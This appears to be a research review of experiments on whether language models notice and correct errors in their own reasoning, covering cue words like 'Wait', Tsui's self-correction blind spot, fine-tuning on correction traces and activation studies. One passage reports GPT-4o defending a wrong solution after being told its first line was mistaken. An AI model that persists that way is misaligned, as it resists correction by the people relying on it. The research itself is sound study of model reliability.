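The researchers tested 40 checkpoints with 7, 13 or 32 billion parameters, trained on between 38 billion and 6 trillion tokens. They drew questions on mathematics, code, logic and trivia from six sources. In most cases, a stronger model wrote reasoning with a deliberate error that led to a wrong answer. The researchers gave a checkpoint the question and the faulty reasoning, added the word "Wait," and recorded whether it then reached the right answer. In a separate test, they used the checkpoint's own faulty reasoning.

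Across the 240 pairings of six sources with 40 checkpoints, the checkpoint corrected at least one planted error in 231 and at least one of its own errors in 154.

The "at least one" criterion is very easy to meet by luck when there are many errors to correct. GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, has 9,070 planted errors. A checkpoint that found the right answer by luck once in a thousand tries would almost certainly correct at least one of them, and the pair would count. The 32-billion-parameter models had only 50 errors of their own to correct in a cleaned-up version of GSM8K, where the same luck would produce a success about 5% of the time. Every source had fewer of the models' own errors than planted ones, so part of the drop from 231 to 154 comes from the smaller number of errors.

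Models can also correct a wrong answer by guessing. One of the sources, BIG-Bench Hard, has 27 kinds of task, of which 23 are multiple choice and seven offer only two options. When there are only two options, a model that abandons the wrong answer is left with the right one. In another example, a model calculated that a mixture of drinks contained 14.67 liters of water, because it treated a spilled liter of orange drink as a liter of pure water. After "Wait," it objected that 14.67 isn't a whole number and suggested rounding up to 15, which happens to be correct.

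The trend over training is better evidence than the counts. Accuracy on planted errors had an average correlation of 0.76 with the logarithm of the compute spent on pretraining, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. For the models' own errors, the correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.69 and averaged about 0.36. How often the checkpoints said that something was wrong with their own answer rose more steadily than their accuracy in correcting it, with an average correlation of about 0.72. Pretraining seems to have taught them to say that an answer is wrong sooner than to correct it. But the design exaggerates this gap, because the researchers kept only the questions that every checkpoint of a given size answered wrongly, even the best-trained one.

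Some of the credit belongs to the word "Wait". Shah and colleagues compared it with no added word at all and with "Wait, I made a mistake" on the cleaned-up word problems. Accuracy with "Wait" fell between the two and fitted the formula

accuracy with "Wait" = e × A + (1 − e) × B

where e is the share of items on which the model says openly that there is an error, A is its accuracy after "Wait, I made a mistake", and B is its accuracy with no cue and no mention of an error. If e is 30%, A is 50% and B is 10%, the result is 22%. Accuracy improved during pretraining even without a cue, so the models were learning something about errors from ordinary text. However, every item contained a mistake, and a model that objected to everything would have lost nothing. The experiment measures recovery from errors and doesn't show whether a checkpoint can tell a sound solution from a flawed one.

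Shah and colleagues were surprised to see this much in models trained on ordinary web pages, but those pages do contain some criticism. Shah's paper cites the DCLM dataset, and Wettig and colleagues found that its quality filter raises the share of both comment sections and Q&A forums.

### The same mistake in two places

A model may leave an error alone because it lacks the knowledge to correct it, or because it does not use the knowledge it has. Tsui built Self-Correction Bench to separate these cases by presenting the same error, word for word, in two ways. Suppose the question is 1 + 1 and the wrong answer is 3. In one version, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model replies. In the other, the user asks only the question, and the model continues a reply that already starts with the wrong answer, as if the model had written it.

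Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own ÷ accuracy when it is the user's)

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached the right answer on 65.2% of grade-school problems when the planted error was in the user's message and on 1.9% when it was in the model's own reply. Its blind spot, the relative drop in accuracy, is 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 97.1%. The average blind spot across 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. Tsui used three test sets: 286 trivial questions like 1 + 1, 1,313 grade-school problems with planted errors, and 448 PRM800K solutions containing real model errors.

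Adding "Wait" after the error, with no further training, reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. On the grade-school problems, average accuracy on the models' own errors rose from 18.3% to 79.6%, close to the 88.1% they reached on errors in the user's message. Adding "But" or "However" raised this accuracy to about 60%. Most of these models were clearly capable of solving the problems.

Still, the score depends on the final answer, so a model can earn it by solving the problem again without finding the mistake. The model also has to write a new reply to a user's message, whereas it can easily stop after a reply that already ends in an answer. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who wrote the error from the effect of where it appears.

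This difference shows up in the models' internal activations. Tsui averaged the change in activations between the two versions, then shifted the activations by that amount while the model processed its own error. With a strong enough shift, Llama's accuracy on the grade-school problems rose from 1.9% to 31.4%, whereas a random shift of the same size gave 2.8%. "Wait" barely moved the activations in that direction, so it probably works in a different way.

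In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model names a wrong claim and rejects it, which is closer to criticism. They inserted the claim into the model's own reasoning and asked the model to audit that reasoning. In other versions, the same claim also appeared as a user's message, a calculator's output or an entry in the system's memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these outside labels significantly raised the rate at which the model flagged the claim, and the best label added between 23 and 93 percentage points. Llama-3.3-70B never flagged the claim in its own reasoning about ordering puzzles, but flagged it 93.3% of the time when it also came from the user. For another model, repeating the claim inside its own reasoning added only 6.7 points, so the extra mention doesn't explain the effect.

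Final answers hardly changed, because the models often worked out the right result without pointing out the wrong one. Chen and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning gives a model plenty of practice in responding to outside claims but little in rejecting its own reasoning. This is close to the scarcity claim applied to post-training. Each combination had only 30 tasks, all chosen because the model had failed to correct the error without an instruction to audit, so the rates don't show how common the problem is in ordinary use. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, flagged the claim every time, whatever its label.

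### What 5,306 corrections changed

Tsui also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on 5,306 short reasoning traces containing corrections. More than 98% of the traces were not about mathematics. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on each test set before and after fine-tuning.

| Test set | Own error, before | Own error, after | User's error, before | User's error, after | Blind spot, before | Blind spot, after |
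|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 13.6 | 61.9 | 79.7 | 67.8 | 82.9 | 8.8 |
| Grade-school problems | 1.9 | 36.3 | 65.2 | 55.6 | 97.1 | 34.7 |
| PRM800K solutions | 2.0 | 23.2 | 18.1 | 29.5 | 88.9 | 21.2 |

The blind spot shrank by 76.0% on average, but it is a ratio that depends partly on accuracy on users' errors, and part of the improvement on two of the test sets came from a drop in that accuracy. Without the drop, the blind spot would have fallen to 22.3% instead of 8.8% on the trivial questions, and to 44.3% instead of 34.7% on the grade-school problems. The model still became much better at correcting its own errors. These gains carried over to mathematics even though the traces were about other subjects, which suggests that the model learned a habit of reconsidering rather than new mathematics.

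DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B from the same pretrained model on about 600,000 reasoning traces, so it gives a rough idea of the effect of much more of this data. Averaged over the three test sets, accuracy on the model's own errors was 5.8% for the ordinary Llama, 40.5% after training on Tsui's 5,306 traces and 51.7% for the DeepSeek version. The first few thousand traces raised accuracy about three times as much as the next several hundred thousand. The two training runs differed in other ways, so the comparison is only rough, but the gains level off early, as expected if the pretrained model already had the ability and wasn't using it.

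But the larger dataset did more than bring out an ability the model already had. Accuracy on users' errors in the PRM800K solutions rose from 18.1% to 49.1%, and an unused habit of self-correction can't explain an improvement on someone else's mistakes. The extra traces probably also made the model better at mathematics.

### Mistakes that models really make

Tests with planted errors show that a model can have knowledge it doesn't use, but not how often this happens with its natural mistakes. Tsui therefore collected errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the models as the user's. The models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the source of the errors.

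Tsui treats these figures as a lower bound on how many errors the models had the knowledge to catch. The figures may include some lucky second attempts, and the samples were small (76 to 274 errors), so the lowest figure has a margin of error of 3.4 points either way. For the other 90% or so of errors, nobody can tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or failed to use it even on a user's error. The 64.5% average is therefore a poor guide to how many everyday mistakes a cue could fix.

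An explicit hint doesn't always help either. In a footnote to *Physics of Language Models*, Ye and colleagues report that GPT-4o could keep defending a wrong solution even when they told it they were very sure its first line contained a mistake.

Studies of models' internal activations also suggest that pretraining builds some of the mechanisms models use to find errors. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a pattern in the activations of a base model (one without post-training). Adding this pattern to a reasoning model's activations makes that model backtrack, but adding it to the base model's activations does not. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) similarly argues that pretraining supplies the mechanisms for reasoning in general, and that later training teaches the model when to use them.

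These results suggest that the shortage is in post-training rather than pretraining. Tsui's counts show that ordinary instruction sets contain very few correction markers, so a model may learn from them to answer and stop. But Tsui added corrections to a model that had already been through post-training, so the experiment doesn't prove that post-training suppressed anything. To show that, researchers would have to run the same test on a model just before and just after post-training.

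The blind spot also explains only part of the weakness in judging. Reasoning models have little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests, but Kong and colleagues found that strong models still accept many of the flawed proofs they judge.

### Is judging limited by the ability to solve?

A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognize a wrong answer to it. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports this with an experiment that applied reinforcement learning to models that reasoned poorly in Korean, then gave them 100 of their own failed solutions from each of two mathematics benchmarks. The training didn't bring out self-correction in Korean or effectively improve the models' reasoning.

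But solving ability can't be the whole explanation. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then inserted an error, such as 15 in place of 1.5, and the original model continued without being prompted to check. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems each model solved.

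| Model | No planted error | Planted error in its own solution |
|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 |

Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-R1 solved the same share of the original problems, but R1 recovered from planted errors about twice as often. The small models solved nearly nine problems in ten but recovered from planted errors in about one in ten. Larger models recovered more often, which fits the idea that general ability matters, but the two models with reasoning training did best. QwQ's score fell to 24.0% when it had to continue a solution another model had begun, so its skill seems to depend partly on working in its own style.

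Wu and colleagues also considered whether training on planted errors had failed because checking a multiplication step takes about as much work as doing it. They added small Sudoku puzzles, where checking a move only requires looking for a repeated number or another possible entry. The training raised Sudoku accuracy by about 10 points for two of the three models and not at all for the third. Recognition of natural errors still collapsed, so easier checking didn't solve the problem. Recognizing an error also didn't guarantee correcting it. In multiplication, the best model flagged 78% of natural errors but corrected only 40%, and in a quarter of its failures it repeated the original mistake.

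*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that the most accurate of three models, at 94%, corrected only 16.7% of its errors, while the two weaker ones, GPT-3.5 and a Claude model, corrected 26.8% and 29.1%. This is only weak evidence against the solving explanation, because a model that gets 94% right has only the hardest problems left to correct. The detection rates are more informative. GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors, but the Claude model detected only 10.1%, fewer than it corrected, so it must have reached some right answers simply by trying again.

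### Is the training objective to blame?

The text that follows a mistake in a corpus usually agrees with it, and pretraining fits the model to that pattern. Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in OLMo-2. After misleading reasoning, its checkpoints gave a higher probability to the wrong answer the reasoning led to than to the correct one. The gap narrowed during pretraining and was close to zero for some of the 32-billion-parameter checkpoints.

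A model that has seen little criticism could recognize errors without correcting them. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 5% of the steps in a corpus are wrong, and that writers put "Wait" after 2% of the wrong steps and 0.1% of the correct ones. A model that matches these proportions will interrupt itself after only 2% of its mistakes, even if it recognizes every one. But about 51% of the steps followed by "Wait" in this corpus are wrong, so when someone else supplies the word, the model should look for an error. Rare corrections can therefore be enough to teach a model what a correction is, even though it also learns to make them rarely.

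The objective and the scarcity of corrections both contribute in this example, because the objective makes the model copy a corpus that contains few corrections. The objective alone isn't at fault, since Tsui's fine-tuning greatly improved self-correction by adding corrections with the same kind of next-token prediction.

Some evidence does point to the objective. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on mixtures of normal answers and self-corrections, then pushed it off topic by altering its activations. The more self-corrections the mixture contained, the more often the model interrupted itself and started again, but its new attempts were no more successful. We would expect this if the model had learned only the form of correction. However, the researchers kept altering its activations while it tried again, which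 may have kept success low whatever the model had learned.

Others look for the cause in how models generate text. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) gives a mathematical account of the blind spot in token-by-token generation. Its review of earlier work concludes that training models to correct themselves works because of feedback on outcomes. The gains from rewarding correct verdicts fit this conclusion, but Tsui's result suggests that imitating good corrections can also be very effective.

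### Why a small fine-tuning run worked here

Tsui succeeded with LoRA, whereas in *Physics of Language Models* LoRA couldn't make up for a lack of corrections in pretraining, even when it was trained on as many tokens as pretraining had used. The most likely reason is that the models were pretrained on different text. Ye and colleagues' models had seen only correct solutions to synthetic problems. Llama-3.1-8B was pretrained on a vast amount of web text, in which people sometimes correct themselves and each other, so LoRA may only have had to bring out an existing skill.

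The two studies also measured different things. Tsui counted how often models recovered from errors they were shown, most of them planted, while Ye and colleagues counted how many problems models solved from scratch, where every error was the model's own.

Ye and colleagues suggest why a model that has never seen a correction might notice a mistake, but only after making it. To name the next quantity, the model has to choose among all the candidates, and it may choose one it can't calculate yet. When it then tries to calculate that quantity, it can find that a value is missing. Checking one named candidate is easier than choosing among many, and a model can learn to do it from correct solutions alone. Ye and colleagues conjecture that repair is harder because the model has to revise the internal computation that led to the wrong choice.

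Researchers could test this reading by pretraining two copies of a model on web text, with as many corrections and critiques as possible removed from one copy's corpus. They would then give both copies Tsui's 5,306 traces. If the removed text supplies the skill, the filtered copy should gain much less from the traces. If both gain equally, either the filter missed too much or the skill comes from ordinary finished text.
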